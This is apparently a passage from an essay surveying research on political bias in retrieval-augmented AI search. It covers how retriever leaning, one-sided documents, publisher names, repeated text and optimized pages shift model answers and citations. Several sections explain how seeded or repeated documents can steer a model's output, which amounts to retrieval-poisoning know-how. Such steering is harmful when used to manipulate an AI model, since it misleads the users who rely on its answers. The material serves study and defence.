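The most detailed test is in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, where Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) examined whether the leanings of a RAG system's parts predict the leaning of the whole. They asked six open models from 2024 to choose between a liberal and a conservative answer to each of 200 political questions. One question asks how changing the minimum wage affects workers and businesses. The possible answers are that a raise improves living standards for low-income workers, or that it leads to job losses and hurts small businesses. Both can be true, so the choice shows more about which effect a model prioritizes than about which facts it accepts.

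Each model answered once from memory and once with the document that the retriever ranked highest. The documents came from a collection of social media posts, news articles, congressional newsletters and other political texts. A conservative answer scored +1 and a liberal answer −1, so a model's average could range from −1 (always liberal) to +1 (always conservative). The retriever's score used the same scale for the leaning of the documents it returned, with 0 for a document that leaned both ways or neither. It scored −0.43, meaning it returned mostly liberal documents.

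Meta's Llama 8B scored −0.85 from memory and −0.50 with retrieval, a fall from about 185 liberal answers out of 200 to about 150. Google's Gemma 9B became more liberal with retrieval, going from −0.14 to −0.25. Both moved towards the retriever's score of −0.43, but from opposite sides. Whether retrieval appears to reduce or increase political bias therefore depends on which model is tested.

Kim and colleagues then retrained the retriever to favour conservative documents, more strongly in some versions than in others, and connected 20 versions to each model. As the retriever's score rose, the system's score rose with it in roughly a straight line. They describe the relation as

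R = s × E + L + error

where R is the system's score, E is the retriever's, L is the model's own score without documents, and s is the sensitivity, meaning how much of a change in the retriever reaches the answer. If s is 1, moving the retriever by 0.2 moves the system by 0.2. If s is 0, the retriever's leaning makes no difference.

They present the slopes as charts, but two of their published scores for each model give a rough estimate. Llama 8B's system score rose from −0.50 to 0 while the retriever's rose from −0.43 to 0.40, so s is about 0.50 divided by 0.83, or 0.6. The last column of the table gives this estimate for all six models.

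| Model | From memory (L) | With the original retriever (R) | Retriever score needed for a neutral system | Sensitivity (s), rough estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.85 | −0.50 | 0.40 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.89 | −0.50 | 0.11 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.81 | −0.47 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.81 | −0.52 | 0.53 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.14 | −0.25 | 0.43 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.22 | 0.1 |

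A question about the government's role in the move to renewable energy illustrates high and low sensitivity to retrieved passages. The original retriever returned a passage calling for the government to buy more clean energy, and Llama 8B chose the answer in favour of public investment. A retrained retriever returned a passage in which Republicans rejected conservation "through government fiat". Given this passage, Llama 8B switched to the free-market answer, while Gemma 9B chose public investment.

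Gemma 9B mostly didn't follow the retrieved documents on politics, but its political answers may be a special case. It followed documents closely in a parallel test, where the models had to name a public figure and the retriever favoured either men or women. The same rough calculation puts its sensitivity there at about 0.85, nearly three times its sensitivity on politics.

### How much of the model's leaning survives

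Under the formula, a system built on a partisan model may stay partisan whatever documents it retrieves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that L is −0.8 and s is 0.5, and ignore the error term. A neutral result requires 0.5 × E to equal 0.8, so E would have to be 1.6, but the scale stops at 1. Even if the retriever returned only conservative documents, the system would score −0.3.

Something like this happened with one model in an additional test, Qwen 2 7B. It had a strong leaning and very low sensitivity, and none of the retrievers could neutralize its leaning.

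But Mistral's real figures are almost the same as the invented ones, and Kim and colleagues brought the model to neutral with a retriever at 0.53. Without the error term, the formula would have required a retriever at about 1.5. It would also predict an impossible score of −1.11 for Llama 8B with the original retriever, when the actual score was −0.50.

The error term is therefore large. Kim and colleagues included it because a document's quality and relevance also affect the answer, and they noted that a neutral retriever does not return the system to the model's own score. On the rough slopes above, a neutral retriever would leave Llama 8B at about −0.24 and Llama 405B at about −0.04, far from the −0.85 and −0.81 that they scored from memory. Giving these models a document seems to displace most of their leaning, apart from any effect of the document's own leaning. The formula is thus a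 good guide to the effect of changing the retriever, but a poor guide to how much of L remains.

This is fairly strong evidence that grounding can take a judgement away from a model. It is also strong evidence for the handover objection, because the judgement went to the retriever. Retraining a retriever with 109 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) was enough to cancel the leaning of Llama 405B, which has about 405 billion. When Kim and colleagues varied the proportions of liberal and conservative documents in the collection, Llama 405B's answers also shifted roughly in line with them.

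For five of the six models, the retriever had to lean conservative to produce neutral answers, though only very slightly for Llama 405B. An engineer who removes all slant from the search step may therefore still get slanted answers, and may have to slant the search on purpose to make them neutral.

The experiment probably exaggerates how much the documents displaced the models' own leanings, because it changed the task as well as the material. When answering from memory, the models had to "choose the best answer". With a document, they had to choose the best answer "based on the CONTEXT". A model that picks the free-market answer after reading a free-market passage may only be reporting, correctly, what the passage supports. Grounded systems are meant to do this, but it means that the fall from −0.85 to −0.50 partly measures how well the models follow instructions.

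The model's own leaning also depends on how questions are worded, so a single value of L doesn't fully capture it. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models on ten contentious topics, swapping contested terms while keeping the substance of each question the same. The swap reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of matched pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones. Wording the 200 questions differently could have given a different value of L, especially since all six main models were open-weight.

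The scores are also rough. Three people who labelled a sample of political documents as left, centre or right agreed with one another only 64% of the time, and the AI judge that scored the documents agreed with them 60% of the time. The test also differs from AI search, where users don't get a single letter based on a single page. A forced choice leaves no room for an answer that gives both effects of a higher minimum wage, which is the answer most people would want.

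### When the documents disagree

A search on a contested question usually returns pages from more than one side. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, collected 1,635 yes-or-no questions and about nine web passages for each, split almost evenly between yes and no. Many of the questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory or whether nuclear power counts as renewable, are more about facts or definitions than about values.

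When given the full, evenly divided set of passages, the four main models changed their original answer on only 10% to 22% of the questions. When Naphade supplied only passages that contradicted the original answer, they changed it in 63% to 68% of cases, and those changes took fewer than two passages on average. The models seem to keep their first answer on most questions unless the evidence is all against it.

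This is a reason to doubt that a balanced set of sources will remove the model's influence, at least when the model has to give a verdict. Balanced sources work better when the model has to describe the disagreement.

Paraphrases of one opposing passage changed 70% to 77% of answers, more than distinct passages did. If that holds for political questions, ten websites that reword the same press release could influence a model's answer more than ten independent articles.

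Two studies disagree about whether retrieved documents sway larger models more. Kim and colleagues found that the largest model in the Llama family was the most sensitive to the retriever's politics, which they attribute to larger models being better at following instructions. Naphade tested ten models from the Llama and Qwen families on 100 questions and found that the larger models' answers shifted less, but the trend is weak. On the fitted curve, the probability of "yes" shifts by an average of about 0.18 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 0.12 for one with 70 billion, and size explains less than half of the variation.

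The headline comparison in the same study is stronger but less convincing. In it, Llama 70B shifts by only 0.0074, about a tenth of the figure for a much smaller model. That is almost exactly the change in Llama 70B's average probability of "yes", from 0.681 to 0.688, and movements towards yes and towards no cancel out in that average. Such a small shift is hard to reconcile with the model reversing its answer on 12% of the questions.

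Both results may be right under the conditions each tested. A larger model could be better at obeying an instruction to answer from one document, but also more confident in its own answer when nine documents conflict. We can't assume that newer and larger models generally follow their sources more, or less, than older and smaller ones.

### True but one-sided documents

In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in a setup closer to AI search. They asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to answer 210 contested questions on 42 topics. For each question, the model read the five highest-ranked documents and wrote an answer of three to five sentences. They then expanded the collection with documents that argued only for, or only against, the proposal in question.

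The added documents were one-sided but not false. Two people checked 252 of the 588 and eventually judged that all of those made verifiable claims that their sources supported, so fact-checking would not have removed them.

OpenAI's GPT-5 mini labelled each answer as for the proposal (+1), neutral (0) or against it (−1), and the stance score was the average of these labels. Before the experimenters added documents, the score was +0.043. When the added documents made up an average of 18.9% of the for-and-against material on a topic, the score rose to +0.373 if they favoured the proposal and fell to −0.325 if they opposed it. A score of +0.373 means that answers in favour outnumbered answers against by 37 percentage points. The model, questions and instructions were the same in both directions, so the documents caused the gap.

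Smaller additions had smaller effects. The scores were +0.115 and −0.129 at a share of 6.4%, +0.230 and −0.197 at 11.9%, and +0.297 and −0.234 at 14.4%.

The 18.9% figure leaves out the tens of thousands of other documents in the collection. The added documents were well under 1% of the whole collection, but the model never saw most of it. Of the five documents it read for each question, an average of 1.7 were added ones when these favoured the proposal and 1.4 when they opposed it. So about a third of what the model read was added material, which helps explain the size of the shift.

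Yang and colleagues repeated the test at the 18.9% level with four models from other developers.

| Model | Documents added in favour | Documents added against | Distance between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.373 | −0.325 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.370 | −0.424 | 0.79 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +0.435 | −0.353 | 0.79 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | +0.495 | −0.314 | 0.81 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.318 | −0.095 | 0.41 |

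Every model's answers shifted with the documents. Gemma's shifted least, as its predecessors' had in the earlier experiment, although the two studies measure different things. Gemma also had the most missing answers, up to 18 of 210 in one condition, because it refused or a content filter blocked the response.

These results show that the documents have a large effect, but they provide little evidence about what remains of the model's own leaning. Yang and colleagues didn't test the models without documents, so there is no L to compare with. The score also doesn't measure political direction, because "for" could be the liberal side of one proposal and the conservative side of the next. A model that always took the liberal side could score close to zero if the proposals were evenly mixed.

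Treating zero as neutral is also an assumption. It counts an equal number of answers for and against as no slant, whatever the quality of the arguments, and other definitions of balance would set a different target. An AI judge assigned the labels, and the researchers checked them against labels that people had reviewed. One label per answer can miss smaller tilts, such as unsupported sentences that lean one way. A language model also wrote the added documents, and all the tests used English and one retriever, so real advocacy pages might have a stronger or weaker effect.

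### Changing the documents or warning the model

If a one-sided set of documents produces one-sided answers, a developer can try to balance the set or tell the model to account for the imbalance. Yang and colleagues compared these two approaches.

To balance the documents, they used a small classifier that labelled each retrieved document as for, against or neutral. The system then gave the model two documents for the proposal, two against and one neutral, searching further down the ranking if a group was short. Alternatively, they used an extra instruction to tell the model that its documents might be unbalanced and that it should weigh the strongest evidence from both sides equally. They also tried two simpler ways of choosing documents: picking at random from the top 20, and avoiding documents with similar content. The table gives Claude Opus 4.8's scores at the 18.9% level.

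| What the model received | Documents added in favour | Documents added against |
|---|---|---|
| Top five documents | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Top five, with the warning | +0.256 | −0.291 |
| Five chosen at random | +0.330 | −0.234 |
| Five with varied content | +0.197 | −0.148 |
| Balanced documents | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| Balanced documents, with the warning | +0.024 | +0.019 |

The warning alone removed about a third of the slant in one direction and a tenth in the other. Balancing alone removed more than half in one direction and nearly all of it in the other. Together, they brought the score close to zero and had a similar effect on the four other models.

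The obvious explanation is that a warning can't supply an argument that the documents leave out. A model that reads only about the jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate can soften its tone, but it can't report a fall in poverty that the documents don't mention. The experiment made this worse because its standard instructions limited the model to the retrieved documents. A model free to add arguments from memory might have done more with the warning, but it would then have been choosing the missing arguments itself, which is the kind of influence that grounding is meant to reduce.

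Choosing documents for varied content worked less well than balancing the two sides. When the added documents opposed the proposal, choosing for variety let in slightly fewer of them than balancing did (0.90 per question compared with 0.99), but the answers were more slanted. Varied documents can still all take the same side, as when three articles make three different arguments against a raise. Choosing at random did little to reduce the slant. Kim and colleagues similarly found no noticeable change when they picked at random from the retriever's top eight documents, because most of the eight leaned the same way.

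Balancing didn't seem to make ordinary answers worse. On the original collection, the balanced documents and the warning together raised an AI judge's rating for coverage of arguments from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5, and its rating for source support hardly changed. Two people who compared 50 pairs of answers also preferred the ones from the full method.

A different kind of drawback is that the method still relies on judgements, although the model that writes the answer no longer makes them. Somebody decided that the right mixture was two, two and one, and a classifier that was right about 90% of the time on the added documents decided which side each document was on. A reader who sees five citations has no way of knowing that a quota produced them.

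### Telling the model what to trust

Developers can also tell a model how much weight to give its documents. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on factual questions. They took questions a model had answered correctly from memory and edited one statement in a relevant passage to support a particular wrong answer. Under a strict instruction, the model had to treat the documents as the main source of truth even if they seemed mistaken; under a soft one, it could let its own knowledge override them.

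In one case the correct answer was Tomb Raider, but the edited passage supported Uncharted. The model answered Tomb Raider with the soft instruction and Uncharted with the strict one.

Across fifteen systems and three sets of questions, the strict instruction raised the rate of such errors by an average of 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points. On one set of trivia questions, GPT-5.6 adopted the wrong answer about 20% of the time under the strict instruction and 8% under the soft one. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were about 16% and 6%. So even when told to trust the documents, these models usually did not adopt a claim that contradicted their answers from memory.

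Four systems trained specifically to search behaved differently, adopting the wrong answer about 48% of the time under the strict instruction and still about 38% of the time under the soft one. They also differ from the other systems in other ways, so their training may not be the cause. But if it is, a product built around search could follow its sources closely even when its instructions allow it to doubt them.

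These rates don't carry over directly to questions of value, where a model has no stored fact to compare with a passage. Retrieved passages could change its answers more on these questions, as the large shifts in Yang and colleagues' experiment might suggest, or less, if developers have trained it to stay neutral.

Some evidence suggests that instructions also matter for contested material. *The Impact of Ideological Discourses in RAG* (2026) used articles about controversial and endorsed COVID-19 treatments. The models' answers matched the outlook of the articles they received, and matched it more closely when the prompt also described that outlook. *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?* (2026) found that the sampling temperature, which sets how random the model's word choices are, also affected the match. The size of this effect depended on the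 prompt and the rest of the design.

A developer who wants to keep the model's opinions out of its answers therefore has a reason to choose strict instructions, but these make the model more likely to repeat its sources' errors and may bring little gain in accuracy in return. In a separate check of 500 questions with two small models, Zhou and colleagues found that strict instructions raised the rate at which the models adopted wrong answers by 14.0 and 9.7 percentage points. They found no clear increase in how often accurate documents corrected a model's wrong answers.

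The minimum-wage question needs both kinds of answer. Suppose a system retrieves only the Senate Republicans' press release. Under soft instructions, a model that had learned the Congressional Budget Office's findings in training could add the average job-loss estimate, the fall in poverty, and its own view of which mattered more. Strict instructions would discourage all three.

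## Which sources are retrieved, preferred and cited

If answers mostly follow the documents a system retrieves, it matters a lot which documents it retrieves. Researchers can study this from outside by putting thousands of questions to AI search services and counting the pages cited. The largest set of news citations examined this way contains very few from right-leaning outlets. Whether that is a slant, and whether AI is responsible for it, depends on what researchers compare the citations with. Controlled experiments reveal more about the model's role, and they show that the publisher's name often affects a model's choice between articles more than the text does.

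### What AI search cites

In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, Kai-Cheng Yang (2025) analysed 24,069 conversations held between March and May 2025 on AI Search Arena, a platform where people put their own questions to two AI search models and can pick the better response. Many other audits use questions that researchers wrote or collected. The conversations involved 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, and the responses contained 366,087 citations, 9% of which led to news outlets.

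Yang scored each outlet's politics using data on who had shared its pages among more than 1.5 million Twitter users whom other researchers had matched to US voter registrations. A score of −1 means that mostly Democrats shared the outlet, and +1 means that mostly Republicans did. Yang counted outlets below −0.33 as left-leaning and those above 0.33 as right-leaning. The quality scores combine several existing reliability ratings and cover only rated outlets. The table gives shares of each provider's news citations.

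| Provider | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | High quality | From the 20 most-cited outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 0.3% | 96.2% | 67.3% |
| Google | 26.3% | 0.8% | 92.2% | 31.9% |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 1.2% | 89.7% | 28.5% |

Nearly all the other citations went to centrist outlets. Reuters and the Associated Press received more than a third of the citations from OpenAI's models. OpenAI has content agreements with several of the outlets its models cited most, including the Associated Press and the Financial Times, which may partly explain this pattern. Models from the same provider cited much the same outlets, but providers differed a lot, so a person's choice of service has a large effect on which news outlets they see.

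Goldman expected competition to limit the slant of search engines, but Yang found no sign of competitive pressure on the choice of news sources. In 1,534 comparisons where both responses cited news, neither the political leaning nor the quality of the outlets predicted which response people preferred. Most of the questions were not about politics, though, so users had little reason to care which outlets were cited.

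The political figures deserve limited weight because 91% of all citations in the same data went to pages that are not news. Left-leaning news outlets received only about 2%. An answer on the minimum wage might cite the Congressional Budget Office, a trade union and a restaurant association, and the political figures would include none of these citations.

In *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) covered all kinds of websites. They submitted 55,936 queries, mostly based on topics trending in the US in the summer of 2025, to six AI search services and to Google and Bing. An AI response cited 4.3 pages on average, while a page of search results listed 10.3. Of all domains in the data, 37% appeared only in the AI services' citations. xAI's Grok cited no websites in 82% of its responses and Gemini cited none in 38%, so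 readers of those responses can't tell whether the model used any documents.

*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026), the audit of 11,500 queries mentioned earlier, found that Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini had few sources in common. The top source came from one of the 1,000 most popular websites for 52.7% of queries in ordinary search, 40.0% in AI Overviews and 32.6% in Gemini. Both AI services were less likely than ordinary search to use government and educational sites, and more likely to use Google's own, such as YouTube. A question about the minimum wage, for example, could return fewer links to labour statistics and more links to videos about those statistics.

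These results are compatible with the concentration in the news data because the two cover different sets of sources. A few large outlets dominate news citations, especially at OpenAI. Across the web as a whole, Zhang and colleagues found that all six AI services spread their citations slightly more evenly than Google or Bing did. The worry that grounding concentrates influence in a few dozen publishers is therefore well founded for OpenAI's news citations in 2025, but has much less support for AI search in general.

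### A left tilt, compared with what?

The simplest baseline is an equal number of citations to left- and right-leaning outlets. Against that baseline, Yang's figures show a large tilt to the left, from about 20 left-leaning citations for each right-leaning one at Perplexity to nearly 50 at OpenAI. But an equal split would be an odd baseline if one side had published twice as much reporting on the question.

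The citations could also be compared with all the news that outlets publish, or with each outlet's share of the audience, but Yang did neither. Counting everything published would give a site that copies agency reports as much weight as the agency, while weighting by audience share would favor popular outlets regardless of quality. Fox News is one of the most widely used news sources in the United States, so right-leaning outlets must have far more than 1% of the American audience. Measured against audience share, the citations would almost certainly still tilt left, though probably by less.

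The left-leaning label on foreign outlets reflects which Americans shared them on Twitter, which is a poor guide to their politics at home. Four of the 20 outlets that Google's models cited most have this label, and three of those are Al Jazeera, The Hindu and the Chinese portal Sina. For OpenAI's models, three of the five left-leaning outlets are El País, Le Monde and the Russian business site RBC. The New York Times, CNN and the Guardian are labelled centrist.

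Other researchers label the first two left-leaning. *How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025) describes a test in which models were supposed to use ten listed outlets but often used others. ChatGPT and Claude mostly cited the Washington Post, the New York Times and CNN, all labelled left-leaning, and rarely cited Fox News, the New York Post or the Washington Examiner. Using those labels would make the left-leaning share in Yang's data much higher, while excluding the foreign outlets would lower it. The right-leaning share would probably stay tiny in both cases, so it is the more dependable finding.

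Ordinary search is the natural baseline for someone deciding whether to use AI search. Zhang and colleagues scored sources from −10 (left) to +10 (right) using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets. Google's results averaged −0.53 and Bing's −1.18.

| AI search service | Average score | Compared with Google | Compared with Bing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | −0.63 | 0.10 further left | 0.55 further right |
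| Gemini | −0.73 | 0.20 further left | 0.45 further right |
| Copilot | −0.97 | 0.44 further left | 0.21 further right |
| Google AI Mode | −1.02 | 0.49 further left | 0.16 further right |
| Perplexity | −1.20 | 0.67 further left | 0.02 further left |
| Grok | −1.25 | 0.72 further left | 0.07 further left |

Compared with Google, all six AI services shift people's sources to the left, but compared with Bing, four shift them to the right and two make almost no difference. All the gaps are under one point on a 20-point scale.

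Ordinary search engines also differ in the results they return. Grossman and colleagues compared Google's results with Bing's for 100 queries, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to higher-ranked results. The overlap was 0.14. Across the full set of queries, Google Search overlapped more with AI Overviews (0.23) and with Gemini (0.21). People haven't worried much about the difference between Google and Bing over the years, perhaps because so few use Bing.

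*Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure* (Minici, Consonni and colleagues, 2025) compared Google News with three models that had web search. Every evening for a week in May 2025, the researchers asked the models for the latest news on 24 topics. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned outlets that were further to the right than those on Google News, and Gemini 2.0 Flash returned outlets slightly further to the left. Google News gave more prominence to the New York Times and the Guardian than the models did, and a service that uses those papers less will look right-leaning by comparison even if it doesn't mainly cite right-leaning outlets. Claude also returned more pages from official bodies and campaign groups, including the White House and the American Civil Liberties Union, which are not neutral substitutes for a newspaper.

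Any political tilt in the sources that AI search systems cite could plausibly be a side effect of selecting for reliability. If the rating lists give lower marks on average to outlets that Republicans share, a system that followed the lists would cite few of those outlets even if it ignored politics. But this explanation depends on the lists, and they don't agree. Minici and colleagues compared the outlets that three models returned with those from Google News. By Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, GPT-4o mini's outlets were more factual than Google News's, Claude's were slightly less factual, and Gemini's were about the same. By a list that Wikipedia's editors maintain, all three models returned outlets that were more reliable than Google News's.

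One website's rating can change the overall result of a credibility audit. In Zhang and colleagues' audit, Wikipedia accounted for nearly a third of the rated sources and scored −0.9 for credibility on a scale of −10 to +10. Gemini cited it most and had the lowest average score. Bing had the highest, partly because 28% of its rated sources were pages on bing.com, which scored 6.3. These scores are weak evidence that Bing's results are more trustworthy than Wikipedia.

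### Counting parties instead of publishers

The audits described so far classify publishers. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* counts which parties, politicians and issues appear in the results, and its main finding is in the opposite direction. Before the 2024 European Parliament election, automated browsers in five countries sent neutral queries such as "european parliament parties" to Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo. The researchers looked for political names in the web addresses and headlines on the first page of results.

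Google mentioned the radical right far more than its electoral strength would suggest. The radical right's share of mentions was 30 percentage points above its share in the polls and 32 above its result in the previous election, but only 17 above its share of coverage in popular news outlets. ChatGPT, which had no web access in this test, also mentioned the radical right more than polls or past results would suggest, but not more than the news media did.

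In the US part of the audit, 83% of the issues in Google's results mattered more to Republican voters. Without the economy, which matters to nearly everybody, the figure was 62%. Microsoft's Copilot, which did have web access, produced a mix of issues very similar to that of Bing, Microsoft's search engine. This is weak support for the idea that a grounded model inherits the leanings of its search engine, because the audit collected only about 200 answers from the two models.

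Nobody recorded whether the mentions were favourable. A left-leaning newspaper that often warns its readers about the far right would add to a left tilt in Yang's audit and to a right tilt in this one. Both counts can be correct because they measure different things, but neither measures the stance of the answers.

The audits indicate that AI search in 2025 cited few outlets with a right-leaning audience, and that ordinary search had a left tilt of similar size. They can't establish how much the model contributes, because outsiders see only the final citations, after both the search engine and the model have selected sources. To separate the two effects, researchers have to control which documents the model receives.

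### The name of the publisher

Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, collected 1,340 pairs of news articles from 2024. Each pair covered the same event, with one article from a left-leaning outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet. For each pair, they wrote a question that both articles could answer. Human judges checked a sample of 50 and found the two articles equally relevant in 94% of cases. A model then read both articles, with the outlets' names, and answered the question with citations.

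The researchers summarized the citations in an index:

index = 100 × (left − right) ÷ (left + right)

Here "left" and "right" are the numbers of citations to left-leaning and right-leaning articles. The index would be 0 if a model cited both equally often and 100 if it cited only left-leaning articles.

All five models scored above zero, meaning they cited the left-leaning article more often. Scores ranged from 5.0 for the smaller of two Qwen models to 10.6 for the larger, with GPT-4o at 9.2. Even a score of 10.6 means that only about 55 of every 100 citations went to the left-leaning article. But an answer that cites each article once counts equally for both sides, so the average may hide a stronger preference in the answers that cited only one.

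Six standard retrievers ranked the same pairs with almost no political preference, scoring between −2.8 and 1.6. They match texts to questions, and a source's reputation has little effect on their rankings. In this setup, then, the political tilt came from the model. Commercial search engines use popularity and many other signals, so they could still have a political tilt.

When the researchers removed the outlets' names, the models' preference for left-leaning sources shrank a lot but didn't vanish. When they swapped the names, so that text from a conservative magazine carried the name of a liberal website, the citations largely followed the names. The models also had trouble recognizing an article's politics without the outlet's name. GPT-4o classified 64% of articles correctly from the text alone, little better than guessing between two options, and nearly 100% from the name alone.

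*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with 12 models and 3,855 news events. For each event, a model had to choose between a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article. Most of the larger models chose left-leaning and centrist outlets more often when they could see the outlets' names, and right-leaning articles were chosen more often when they appeared under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Small models showed much weaker preferences.

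The models' preference for left-leaning outlets may reflect the outlets' reputations rather than their politics. In another experiment, Khan and colleagues gave the models two versions of the same story and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. The models' rankings of outlets in such tests matched their choices of news articles. A model could have learned from its training data which outlets have a good reputation among people who write about journalism, and in the United States many of those outlets lean left. Fox News appears frequently alongside the phrase "journalistic standards" in large training collections but still ranks low, so the rankings don't depend only on how often an outlet is mentioned.

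Some of these preferences are sensible ones that a reader would want a research assistant to have. The models chose papers labelled as coming from the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time when recommending medical papers, but only 19% of the time when recommending papers on computer vision.

A source's good reputation is less useful for questions of value than for questions of fact. A model that favours a newspaper for its careful fact-checking will probably also pass on the newspaper's opinions about the minimum wage. This is the kind of hidden judgement to expect if the concealment objection is right.

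Telling models to be fair doesn't work. Dai and colleagues added an instruction to keep citations unbiased, and in nearly all cases the preference for left-leaning outlets grew. Khan and colleagues told models not to favour any source, which had little effect and sometimes made the result slightly worse. Removing source names works better, but it also removes the information that distinguishes a news agency from a hoax site.

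### Officials, newspapers and everybody else

Real outlets have both a political leaning and a reputation, so it's hard to separate their effects. To avoid this problem, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) used invented sources and subjects in *Whose Facts Win?*. They gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about a person, building or event, for example about somebody's nationality. Each table came from a government agency, a newspaper, a named individual or a social media account. They measured how much adding the sources changed the model's probability of choosing each answer.

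Every model ranked the four kinds of source consistently. Overall, government came first and newspapers second, followed by individuals and social media accounts. Of the 13 models, 11 preferred both government and newspapers to either individuals or social media accounts. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. Most models seldom chose the option that the question couldn't be answered, although nothing in the tables could settle it.

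It makes sense to trust the civil registry over a stranger on the internet for a date of birth. The experiment didn't include questions of value, so we don't know whether the same ranking applies to them. If it does, an answer about the minimum wage would favour the labour department and the local paper over a cleaner who lives on $7.25 an hour. The cleaner is a poor source on national employment but may be the best source on what it is like to live on that wage. Tuchman's editors similarly tended to trust people at the head of an institution.

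Repetition can overturn the models' ranking of sources. When Schuster and colleagues showed a table from a social media account twice and the government's table once, all 13 models switched to the social media version, although the second copy came from the same account and added no evidence. When they instead named two different accounts above a single copy, the models stayed with the government's table. Adding a second source therefore had much less effect than repeating the text, which is consistent with Naphade's finding that paraphrases of one passage changed more answers than distinct passages did.

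Telling the model that repetition shouldn't count weakened the effect of repetition but often did not restore the original ranking. Extra training combined with an instruction to consider credibility worked better, reducing the effect by up to 79%, though the researchers tried this on only one small model. A real system can also filter out exact duplicates before the model reads them, but reworded copies are harder to catch.

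### Pages that somebody wants cited

Some large publishers have already withdrawn from Gemini's answers. Grossman and colleagues found 21 popular publishers that Gemini never cited, including the New York Times, CNN, the BBC and Reuters. All of them had used a website setting to tell Google not to use their content for Gemini. AI Overviews also cited sites with this setting less often than ordinary search did, even though the setting doesn't apply to AI Overviews, and the reason is unclear. An auditor who found that Gemini never cites the New York Times might mistake the newspaper's decision for the model's preference.

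Other organizations, such as governments, want the opposite. Many governments fund news services that anyone can read for free. FDD (2026), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, warns that AI models can't currently tell state-aligned media from independent journalism. It also argues that AI answers are often more balanced than the pages they cite, so readers who click the links to check an answer end up with more extreme material. The foundation is a Washington think tank that argues for tough policies towards Iran, Russia and China, so evidence of foreign propaganda helps its case.

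There is little independent evidence on this. Minici and colleagues, who had no such campaign to support, found that Gemini gave Anadolu, Turkey's state-run news agency, more prominence than Google News did. Any larger count would first have to define "state-aligned". Al Jazeera, which receives funding from Qatar, was among the three news outlets that Google's models cited most in Yang's data, where it was rated high quality. The outlet that Perplexity cited most was the BBC, which is funded by a compulsory licence fee. Few people would put the BBC and Anadolu in the same category, but they differ in editorial independence, which is harder to measure than funding.

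AI-written pages are a more common kind of source. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. A detection program classified about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated, with the highest share for questions about the environment. Such programs make mistakes, so the figure is approximate. AI-written pages aren't necessarily bad sources, since many press officers now draft with a chatbot and correct the result.

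AI-written pages weaken the main argument for grounding. Suppose a model has a leaning on the minimum wage, someone uses it to write an explainer, and an AI search service retrieves that explainer. The leaning that grounding was supposed to keep out then reappears in the service's answer, attributed to a website. When Grossman and colleagues asked what members of Congress and their defeated opponents were known for, Gemini relied more than ordinary search did on Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI's model writes.

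Companies also sell generative engine optimization, which means adapting pages so that AI search is more likely to cite them. The sellers have an interest in saying that it works, but independent data suggest that it could, to some extent. Zhang and colleagues compared samples of cited pages and found that those in AI search were easier to read and had a slightly more elaborate structure than those in ordinary search. These are only correlations, and a readable page might be cited because it answers the question rather than because it is easy to read.

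In the same audit, most of the AI services cited less popular websites, on average, than Google did. A small group of low-paid workers with a clear web page might therefore do better in AI search than in a ranking that favors well-known sites. Money could still influence which pages get cited, however, because a trade association could produce 50 such pages.

Grossman and colleagues doubt that optimization is dependable. AI Overviews and Gemini had the least in common of any pair in their audit, so a page that succeeds in one may fail in the other. When they ran the same query twice under the same conditions, the two sets of sources overlapped by 0.66 for AI Overviews, compared with 0.78 for ordinary search. This matters more to a shop that wants to be the top result for one phrase than to a political campaign. A campaign can spread its message over many pages and questions, and it needs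 only to succeed more often than its opponents, since a few one-sided documents can shift an answer.

Warnings about campaigns on this scale often cite NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings of news sites and so benefits when people worry about unreliable ones. Schuster and colleagues mention its reports of repeated disinformation as a practical example of the weakness they found. Their experiment is independent evidence for that weakness, but it did not measure how often anyone exploits it, and none of the citation audits traced a cited page to a campaign.

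A source can mislead a model even if it isn't part of a campaign. In December 2025, hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, Grossman and colleagues asked Google who had won. The AI Overview named Paul and cited several sources, but the claim appeared in only one of them, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account.

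## What excerpting and summarizing add or leave out

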